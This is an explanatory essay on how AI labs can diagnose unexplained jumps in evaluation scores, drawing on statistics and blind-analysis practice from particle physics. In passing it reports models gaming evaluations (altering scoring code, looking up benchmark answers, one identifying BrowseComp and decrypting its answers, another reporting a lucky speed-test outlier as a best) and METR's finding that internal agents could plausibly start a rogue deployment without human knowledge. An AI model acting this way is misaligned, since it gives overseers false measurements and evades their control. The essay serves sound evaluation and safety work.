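# How AI labs should handle sudden unexplained jumps in evaluation results

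## Evaluation jumps and their possible causes

An evaluation, or eval, is a scored test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. AI labs, the companies that train the largest models, run evals on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and again before release. They use the scores to help decide which model to sell, what to tell customers, and whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Many evals are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, to track its progress.

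Evaluation scores usually rise gradually from one model to the next. Occasionally one rises far more than anybody at the lab expected, and nobody can explain why. The lab then has to decide what to do before it knows whether the jump came from luck, a broken test or leaked test answers, or is the first sign of an ability that the previous checkpoint lacked.

### From task to score

In its guide to evals for agents (models that work through many steps with tools), Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. For example, bn-fit-modify is a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming work, and requires the model to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. A task's success criteria may be wrong, which can cause errors in the results. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in a policy to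 book a flight, which served the customer better than the expected answer, but the trial counted as a failure.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits and collects its answers. Changing the harness can change a score substantially. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, the research group Epoch AI found differences between harnesses of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

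Computing resources can change a model's score even when the harness stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of Terminal-Bench that differed only in their memory and processor limits. The loosest setting scored 6 percentage points above the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model started solving tasks it had failed before. On the task bn-fit-modify, some models begin by installing a standard bundle of data-science packages, which crashes the job under a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

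The model's answer then has to come back intact. When Epoch AI ran open models through outside hosting companies, some answers arrived cut off or empty, and some requests returned errors, which it scored as failures in that experiment. A lab that reserves hardware for its own evals avoids some of these problems.

A grader (a program, a model or a person) marks each answer right or wrong. Anthropic found that its grader for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had marked some successful submissions as incorrect. Fixing such a fault raises the score even though the model hasn't changed.

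Last, somebody combines the grades into a score and decides which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Labs can also misdescribe how they ran an evaluation. Anthropic corrected its document on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a grading change that the published runs did not use. Baack (2026) argues that the benchmarks in press releases and company blogs are a curated subset, unlikely to reflect everything a company ran.

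### What counts as a jump

A jump is a score change larger than a lab would predict from the earlier trend and the known changes to the model and test. The lab has to write down its prediction before it sees the score, since almost any number looks foreseeable afterward. The prediction needs a range as well as a central estimate, and a list of the known changes, such as a larger model or more computing time per question.

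On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a forecast of how METR's "time horizon" measure would grow. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that it completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

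The older trend, in which the figure doubled a little less than twice a year, implies roughly six and a half hours for a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The measured twelve hours is nearly double that. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with both the old trend and something far above it. Cotra took the result as a sign that the forecast had been too conservative, which seems reasonable, though the interval alone could not establish a jump. The test had too few long tasks left to distinguish between strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

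People also use "jump" for two different patterns. One is a gap between two checkpoints, which the lab can investigate by running both side by side on the same machines. The other is a speedup in progress across many models. Rerunning a single model can't confirm or rule out a speedup, because the evidence is a trend line fitted to many models' results, and that line depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

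A high score from the newest model may be a one-time jump or the start of faster progress, and the two can be hard to tell apart at first. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example. Anthropic combined its benchmarks into a capability index, one number estimated from many tests, and fitted one straight line to earlier models and another to later ones. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models marked the break. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

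The distinction can be tested with more models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off step up and a slope two to three times as steep. A single line fit the fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

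By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The public models alone are still consistent with Mythos being a single step, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased internal models do not fit that reading.

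Those who agree on the slope still disagree about its cause. METR thought AI's own help with research probably drove much of the gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI's trend roughly doubled its slope once in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. METR concedes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

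### Five candidate causes

Chance alone can produce a jump, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Rerunning a test averages out luck in the answers but not in the choice of questions. Picking the best result from many runs makes the problem worse. In one session, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further speed tests, many on identical code, and recorded a lucky outlier as "NEW BEST".

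**Measurement fault.** A defect in the test can skew every run the same way, so rerunning the test reproduces the error. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the apparent improvement disappeared.

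**Contamination or gaming.** A jump may come from contamination, where test questions or answers reach the model during training or testing. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers did not intend it to have. NIST reports that Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% after the company blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. A jump may also come from grader gaming, where the model earns the mark without doing the task, for instance by altering the scoring code.

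A jump can come from **changed elicitation**, meaning changes to the prompts, tools, computing budget or tuning used to bring out a model's best performance. Better elicitation can reveal an ability the model already had. Testing the older model with the same elicitation is the obvious check, but it can mislead. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The older Opus 4.1 did better in the standard harness than in Claude Code, so the new harness helped only because the newer model could make use of it. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard includes a note on the updated set-up.

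**Real capability.** Training has given the model a new ability. This kind of gain should survive all the checks, though it may be narrow. When Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, it found a major advance in building exploits, the step that turns a software weakness into an attack. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit building, so they provide less information about the model's skill at finding weaknesses.

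| If the cause is | Rerun, same set-up | Second harness | Fresh questions | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Gain shrinks, unless the luck lay in the questions | Same as a rerun | Gain disappears | No matching gain |
| Measurement fault | Gain stays | Gain disappears if the fault is in the harness | Gain stays, unless the fault is in the old questions | No gain, unless they share the fault |
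| Contamination or gaming | Gain stays | Memorised answers still help; a loophole may close | Gain from memory disappears; a loophole may remain | Patchy gains, where answers leaked or the loophole recurs |
| Changed elicitation | Gain stays | Gain shrinks unless the new prompts, tools and budget move too | Gain stays | Gains wherever the same set-up helps |
| Real capability | Gain stays | Gain mostly stays | Gain stays | Gains on tests of related skills |

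A rerun is the easiest check, but it can only separate chance from other causes, and it does that imperfectly. If the score drops under a second harness, the old harness may have been faulty, or the new one may not elicit the model's full ability.

Knowing how far scores move when the model has not changed helps in judging a jump. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models with new tasks and infrastructure, and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond agreed closely with its independent runs. A large disagreement between scores on a simple question-and-answer test is therefore a strong hint that something is wrong, but it is a weaker hint on agentic tests, where harnesses matter much more.

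A jump can also have more than one cause. In a widely repeated comparison on a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two figures came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. About 37 points of the 92-point gap therefore came from the change of harness, and about 55 remained when both models used the standard one. Someone who stopped investigating after finding the harness effect would have wrongly dismissed that remaining gain.

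### Two ways to be wrong

A lab can announce a gain that did not happen. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. On follow-up, each contribution was real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. If Anthropic had published the early claims, customers, rivals and governments would have reacted to something that had not happened.

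The opposite mistake is to explain away a gain that is real and possibly dangerous. Labs have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as met when overall progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and AI's own contribution plausibly explains this. Cotra reads METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If a lab wrongly attributed such a speed-up to a quirk of the index it uses to measure progress, it would add safeguards late or not at all.

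Anthropic had to make such a judgment about Mythos Preview. It concluded that human research, not AI assistance, explained the gains it could identify, and that the model did not cross the threshold. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but it kept the details of the interviews confidential, and it held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Lab staff also have a motive to believe a high score on a coding benchmark too quickly, because it helps sell the model, and to doubt a high score on a dangerous skill for too long, because it may bring costly restrictions.

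### The comparison with physics

Experimental physicists face a similar situation, in which large teams work for years with instruments that no single member fully understands, and many members badly want a particular answer. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe one response, which is to hide the answer from the experimenters until they finish the analysis, so that their expectations cannot influence it. They cite at least circumstantial evidence that such bias affected past measurements, and argue that the danger grows as experiments become costlier and harder to reproduce. Training a leading AI model is also expensive and hard to repeat.

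The comparison is limited because a model's score changes with elicitation, while an electron's mass is the same whichever team measures it. Two labs can get different results from the same model and both be right, so a second team has to match the first team's set-up before its result can confirm or refute theirs.

A model may also recognise the test, which a particle detector cannot do. The newsletter Natural 20 relays an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After hundreds of failed attempts, the model concluded that its question looked artificial, searched for known evaluations, identified the benchmark and found the encrypted answers.

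Finally, an AI model may already be in use while the lab checks its results, and it could do harm in that time. Physicists looking for a loose cable don't face this risk from the particles they study. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work while they were still assessing it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

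## Testing whether a jump could be chance

It makes sense to test for chance first because it takes the least time to check, and the model may already be in use while the lab investigates. The lab can use answers it has already collected to estimate how easily chance would produce a jump.

### The standard error of a score

If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the lab drew a new set of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, because the lab wants to measure a skill, not performance on those particular questions. The difference between two separately measured scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

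If one checkpoint scores 40% on a 200-question benchmark and the next scores 55%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The 15-point gain is therefore about 3.0 standard errors. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 0.12% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.0012). The probability that the jump is a fluke is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible a real gain was beforehand.

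### Many benchmarks and many checkpoints

A p-value of 0.0012 would be strong evidence of a real change if the lab had run only that one comparison. But if it runs 30 benchmarks on each of 20 checkpoints, it makes 600 comparisons. If these are independent and there is no real change, an average of about 0.7 of them will have a p-value this low (600 × 0.0012), and the chance of at least one is about even.

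Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes local from global p-values. A local p-value is calculated as if the searchers had looked only where they found the effect. A global p-value is the probability of an equally strong fluke anywhere in the search. In the example, the local p-value is 0.0012 and the global one is about 0.5.

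A simple correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across the 600 comparisons, a jump would need a p-value below 0.00008, or about 3.8 sigma, which on this benchmark means a gain of nearly 19 points. This threshold is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as they do in a lab. Related benchmarks tend to rise together, and an unluckily low score at one checkpoint makes the next look like a jump. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies less crude corrections to every pair of models, including any the user might leave out of a report.

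It's not obvious which comparisons to count. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student might count one analysis and the head of an experiment hundreds, so a 3-sigma result that interests the student may be unremarkable to the head. The same difference arises between an engineer watching one benchmark and an executive watching all of them. Physicists conventionally use the analyst's own search range and state what it was.

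Checking for significance repeatedly as results come in causes a similar problem. A lab that keeps adding questions until a gain looks significant will too often mistake chance for a real gain. Clinical trials avoid this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter significance threshold at each one.

### Pairing, grouping and repeated answers

The 4.9-point standard error is calculated as if the two checkpoints answered unrelated sets of questions. Usually they answered the same ones, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the new checkpoint corrects 42 of the old one's wrong answers but misses 12 questions the old one got right, the net gain is still 30 questions, or 15 points. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points, however, because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both checkpoints. The gain is now about 4.3 sigma, and fewer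 than 0.01 such results would be expected by chance in 600 comparisons. If the lab has kept the individual answers, it can make this comparison without rerunning the evaluation.

Related questions increase the standard error. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages, so a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. If the 200 questions in the example were 40 groups of five, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the benchmark would contain only 40 independent questions, and the unpaired gain would drop from 3.0 sigma to about 1.4.

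Asking each question several times has diminishing returns. Miller calculates that when question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, five answers to each of 200 questions would shrink the standard error to about 68% of what it would be with one answer each. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as independent questions would wrongly calculate 45%. In one of Miller's examples, turning off the randomness in the model's answers triples the lowest variance that repeated answers could achieve, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong.

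Choosing the best of several runs inflates the score. If a lab runs an unchanged model ten times on 200 questions of evenly spread difficulty, the best run will score about four points above the model's average. Comparing that run with a single run of the older checkpoint creates an apparent gain even if the two checkpoints are equally capable. The same happens when a lab tries ten prompts and keeps the one that scores highest. Labs can avoid this by choosing on one set of questions and measuring on another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff do this, adjusting the harness on a small development set and then running the model on a larger, separate test set.

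These mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. After correction, a reported 3-sigma gain would be 1.2 to 1.8 sigma. As a check, the paper's method compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, so a lab that repeats this across its benchmarks can see how often its pipeline produces a "jump" when nothing has changed.

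### Few tasks at the top of the time-horizon measure

A benchmark can have hundreds of tasks but very few at the difficulty that matters for the newest model. For example, the January 2026 version of METR's time horizon benchmark had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. None of the tasks exceeded 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

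*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier version, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon significantly. A commenter on the post compared horizons with plain accuracy. o3 had solved 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about double GPT-5's and triple o3's. That version had 170 tasks, so the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was eight or nine tasks, and each additional task solved added roughly 8 or 9% to the horizon on average.

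A handful of tasks can matter much more than that. When METR (2026) excluded its public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, so the drop mostly shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on which few tasks are in the suite.

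The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the long-run doubling time barely changed.

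METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help until models reach the upper end of the new range of task lengths. To find out whether one model beats another, a lab should compare them task by task. METR notes that the error bars on such comparisons are somewhat smaller than those on each model's time horizon, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

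### The 750 GeV excess

Experienced physicists with good statistics can still get excited about a fluke. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two teams with separate detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, presented an unexpected bump in their data. Both had recorded too many pairs of photons with a combined energy near 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), which could have been explained by a new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson.

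*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reports a local significance of 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma. The global figure allows for the many possible masses and widths the team searched, which raised the chance of a fluke this large from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 56. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) reports that CMS, after adding data from earlier years, had 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma globally.

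Theorists wrote several hundred papers about what the particle might be. One of the earliest, *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), combined the two results and called them "strong evidence for new physics". This had a reasonable basis, because once ATLAS had singled out 750 GeV, CMS's bump at the same energy needed little look-elsewhere correction. But the bumps did not match perfectly. A wide peak fitted the ATLAS data best, and a narrow one the CMS data. The significance of the ATLAS bump also depended on the curve used for ordinary photon pairs. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2016) used a more flexible curve and found a local significance of only 2 sigma.

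By the summer of 2016 both teams had new data, and neither saw a noticeable excess near 750 GeV. The bump had been a statistical fluctuation, which was a fairly likely explanation from the start, given the global figures.

If a model's score jumps on one coding test, a jump on a second test is strong confirmation only if somebody named that test before seeing its score. Someone who searches 29 other benchmarks for a matching gain will often find one.

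### Where five sigma comes from

Particle physicists usually reserve the word "discovery" for results of at least five sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that journals are very reluctant to use the word for weaker results.

The five-sigma rule began as a rough look-elsewhere correction for a whole field. Grosso and colleagues recount that in 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that researchers looking for new particles were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. By chance alone, several of these would reach four sigma and hundreds would reach three, enough to explain the many claimed particles that nobody could confirm. A five-sigma fluke would occur only about once in 35 years. Researchers' enthusiasm also made them more likely to mistake chance bumps for particles.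 A colleague of Rosenfeld's wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first person to use it judged two simulated graphs significant and dismissed his own.

Physicists have since added other reasons. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) lists the history of three- and four-sigma effects that disappeared, the danger that experimenters have underestimated their other errors, and the low prior plausibility of many claims. It adds that a single threshold for all experiments isn't reasonable because these considerations vary so much between them.

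The case for using the five-sigma rule in AI evals is even weaker, because the rule only protects against chance. A systematic error can produce a false result at any level of significance, as when the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. A broken grader or leaked answers could easily produce a ten-sigma jump.

The five-sigma threshold would also make labs miss real gains. On a 200-question benchmark, a jump must be about 24 points to reach five sigma if the results aren't paired by question. If the model's true gain were 15 points, a single comparison would reach five sigma only about one time in 40. Detecting a five-point gain at that level, from a starting score of around 50%, would take about 5,000 questions. Physicists can wait for more data because a real particle will still be there, but a lab that waits to confirm a dangerous ability may be giving people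 access to the model in the meantime.

### Separate bars for investigating, restricting and announcing

A better approach is to set a different standard of evidence for each decision, based on how much harm a mistake would do. Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that searches for anything unusual in a dataset use the initial scan only to find candidates, then test each candidate on independent data to a higher standard. The figures below are proposals, which a lab should adjust for the number of tests it runs.

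Investigating a jump takes little effort, so the threshold for doing so should be low and should use local significance. Suppose five of the 30 benchmarks measure dangerous skills. A lab could investigate any paired gain above two sigma on those five and above three sigma on the rest. Over 20 checkpoints, chance alone would trigger about three investigations, most of which would end with a rerun or a fresh set of questions.

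When deciding whether to restrict a model, the lab should ask whether it can rule out that the model has reached a dangerous level. When physicists rule out a possible particle, rather than claim a discovery, they normally require 95% confidence and make no look-elsewhere correction. Suppose the lab has decided that a score of 60% on the 200-question benchmark would call for stronger safeguards. A score of 55% has a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 61%, so the lab can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and it should restrict access until it can. With only 50 questions, the limit would be about 67%, which gives the lab a reason to build larger tests. Physicists accept 95% partly because somebody will eventually find a particle that they wrongly excluded. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do much more harm, so the lab should treat 95% as a minimum.

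Labs need the strongest evidence when they announce a gain, because rivals, customers and governments may act on it. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, after correcting for the look-elsewhere effect, physicists should believe that a result is not just chance at a threshold probably nearer three sigma than five. Three sigma after correction seems a sensible requirement for labs too. With 600 comparisons, that means about 4.6 sigma before correction. Alternatively, a lab can name one benchmark in advance and reach three sigma on fresh questions, with no correction needed. Either way, it should publish the number of benchmarks and checkpoints it examined, so that readers can make their own allowance for chance.

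## Blind analysis and how to use it on evaluation results

A significance test assumes that nobody adjusted the measurement after seeing the result, but in practice people do, usually without noticing. An engineer who checks the grader only when a score looks wrong will miss bugs that produce scores that look right. Physicists call this experimenter's bias, and many of them hide the results from themselves during analysis to prevent it.

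### How the search for errors biases a result

In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate the ratio, he needed to know the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and not to tell him the true value. He made all his corrections before he measured the angle and calculated the ratio. In his paper he warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that move the result in the desired direction.

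Klein and Roodman call the most common form of this "stopping bias", in which people keep looking for mistakes until the result agrees with what they expected, then stop. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010) gives an example. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a number that relates an iron cylinder's magnetism to its rotation. The theory of the day predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. They knew that stray magnetic fields and poor alignment could spoil the experiment, but once the result matched the theory, they thought they had these problems under control.

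Choosing which data to keep can also bias a result. Oser imagines a student with about 2,500 particle events and ten rules for discarding uninteresting ones. Each rule's cutoff should be about 0.9, so the student tries values between 0.88 and 0.92 and keeps whichever gives the strongest signal. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no signal, this tuning raised the chance of a 3-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%. An eval team makes similar choices when it sets a time limit, decides how often to retry a crashed task, or drops tasks that seem broken.

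### The hidden signal box

One way to hide an answer is to put part of the data off limits. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory used this method around 1990 to look for a forbidden event, the decay of a particle called a kaon into a muon and an electron. The physicists knew what mass and momentum such a decay would show, so they drew a box around those values and did not look at events inside it. They used the events outside the box to choose their rules for discarding background (ordinary events that resemble the signal). After fixing the rules, they opened the box and found no events, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

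The box has to be somewhat larger than the expected signal, because the team can shrink it later but not enlarge it. The team also needs a way to estimate the background inside the box from the data outside it.

A lab can do the same with a held-out set, which is test material kept out of training and away from the people tuning the model. It develops the harness and grader on other questions and leaves the held-out answers ungraded until both are final. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a public version in which developers submit their models before the tasks are revealed, and the organisers publish the tasks and scoring code afterward.

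A hidden box works only if the team knows where the signal will appear, and a lab doesn't know which benchmark will jump. Physicists searching for particles of unknown mass have the same problem. For such searches, Klein and Roodman suggest tuning the analysis on a small part of the data and then applying it unchanged to the rest.

### The hidden offset

A team measuring a single number can instead add a secret amount to it. KTeV, an experiment on kaon decays, programmed its software to report

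hidden value = (±1 × true value) + C

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. The typical size of C was about four times the largest theoretical prediction, so the reported value revealed almost nothing about the true one. The secret sign also hid whether a correction had pushed the true value up or down. KTeV had to remove the sign early to finish studying its systematic errors, but it kept C hidden until a week before it announced the result.

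Physicists on the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used their equipment to hide the result from themselves during the analysis. Muons are particles like electrons but heavier, and they wobble in a magnetic field at a rate that physicists can both measure and predict. An earlier experiment had disagreed with the prediction, which suggested that unknown particles might exist, and the new result could strengthen or weaken that evidence.

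The detectors timed the wobble with a clock that nominally ticks 40 million times a second. Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* explains that in March 2018 two scientists from outside the team set the clock to a frequency that only they knew. The analysts could measure the wobble precisely in clock ticks but couldn't convert ticks into seconds.

Several groups analysed the data, and any group that knew another's answer might have been biased toward it. Each analyst therefore added a second secret offset in software. *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* (Khechadoorian) describes how the analyst picked a string of text and a program scrambled it into a number.

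*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the last steps in analyzing the final dataset. Shortly before unblinding, all the groups switched to one shared offset so they could compare their answers while the true value stayed hidden. The comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven main analyses. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion, compared with a total uncertainty of 139 parts per billion. The team then froze every part of the calculation before learning the clock's true frequency.

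An offset is harder to use when the result is a count, such as an eval score that counts correct answers, because anyone who can see the individual items can count them. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada had this problem when it counted neutrons released by particles from the sun. It mixed in an unknown number of neutrons from another source and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20 and 40%. The analysts could then study every kind of event without knowing the total.

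### The blind injection

A blind injection is a fake signal secretly added to data to test whether a team handles it correctly. LIGO, which operates two gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, and its European partner Virgo agreed to such a test for their 2009–2010 observations. A few members could add fake signals or add none, and they would record what they had done in an envelope that the collaboration would open when the search was complete.

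On September 16, 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal that looked like two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. The scientists nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They knew it might be fake but treated it as real. According to LIGO, they alerted telescopes to look for an afterglow, searched for faults in the instruments, and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and an independent committee checked the work. On March 14, 2011, after a unanimous vote that the evidence was good enough to publish, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

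The injection itself contained errors because the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. The fake signal therefore looked like two black holes instead of the intended neutron star and black hole, and it seemed to come from the wrong part of the sky. The analysts had correctly identified what was in the data, and the errors were discovered only when they compared their results with the injection team.

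The exercise forced the scientists to agree on what they would accept as proof of a detection, which the collaboration had never done before, according to a LIGO (2017) talk. They had those standards when a real signal arrived in 2015. But participants recall in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that they worked as hard as they ever had without knowing whether it was all "a big joke".

### Before and after unblinding

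Before the team reveals the answer, it should fix its selection rules, corrections and error estimates. Oser advises listing every check you would make if the answer turned out to be absurd, then making all of them while it is still hidden. The team should also write down which checks it will allow itself afterward. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that at the BABAR experiment in California, a review committee or a wider group of analysts often had to be satisfied before anyone unblinded a result. For Muon g-2's first result, the whole team voted on whether to unblind. One member told Scientific American that about 170 people on a video call all had to be satisfied before they opened the secret envelopes, with 90% of the papers already written.

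Physicists disagree about what a team should do if someone finds an error after unblinding. A commentary in APS Physics says that the team can neither retract nor revise its answer. Klein and Roodman argue that nobody should publish a number known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. Oser recommends publishing the original answer, the reason it is wrong, and a corrected answer labelled as not blind. This seems the better rule, because readers can see how much the correction changed the result and judge whether the team had a motive to make it.

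The Muon g-2 experiment shows how to correct published results. While analysing its final data, the team found three problems in its earlier results, including a sign error in one correction. Together, the fixes moved one earlier result by 50 parts per billion and another by 98. The team settled all three fixes before unblinding the new data, so the new result could not influence them.

### Objections and replies

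One objection is that a team may miss something obvious in the data it hides. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare decay of the pion, another short-lived particle. An earlier experiment had suggested that fewer than one in a million pions decayed this way, so Richter's team concentrated on removing background. Then they heard that a European team had seen the decay about once in 10,000. When they looked, "the signal was right there", and they could have found it on the first day.

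Partial blinding reduces this risk. The team can explore a small sample freely and keep the rest hidden, or hide only the final answer. An early LIGO search tuned its methods on 10% of the data and left that part out of the final result. An eval team could similarly open a tenth of the questions for anyone to study.

Blinding can also slow the search for systematic errors, because some cross-checks require the real answer, as KTeV found with its secret sign. Klein and Roodman reply that in their examples, analysis slowed only because people checked their work more carefully before unblinding. This is somewhat reassuring, but they chose examples of successful blind analyses.

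In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) makes the more serious objection that blinding does little to prevent false discoveries when physicists have huge amounts of data but only a rough understanding of the background. In such cases, most of the protection comes from checks made after unblinding, which any team would make anyway before announcing an extraordinary result. Chekanov adds that blind analysis has produced no unexpected discovery of new physics in recent decades, but concedes that it is hard to know how many false discoveries it has prevented.

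Much of this applies to evals. Labs have no exact theory of what a model should score, and a broken harness can easily affect a score more than chance does. Blinding can help ensure that the team looks equally hard for faults that raise the score and faults that lower it, but it won't find a broken harness.

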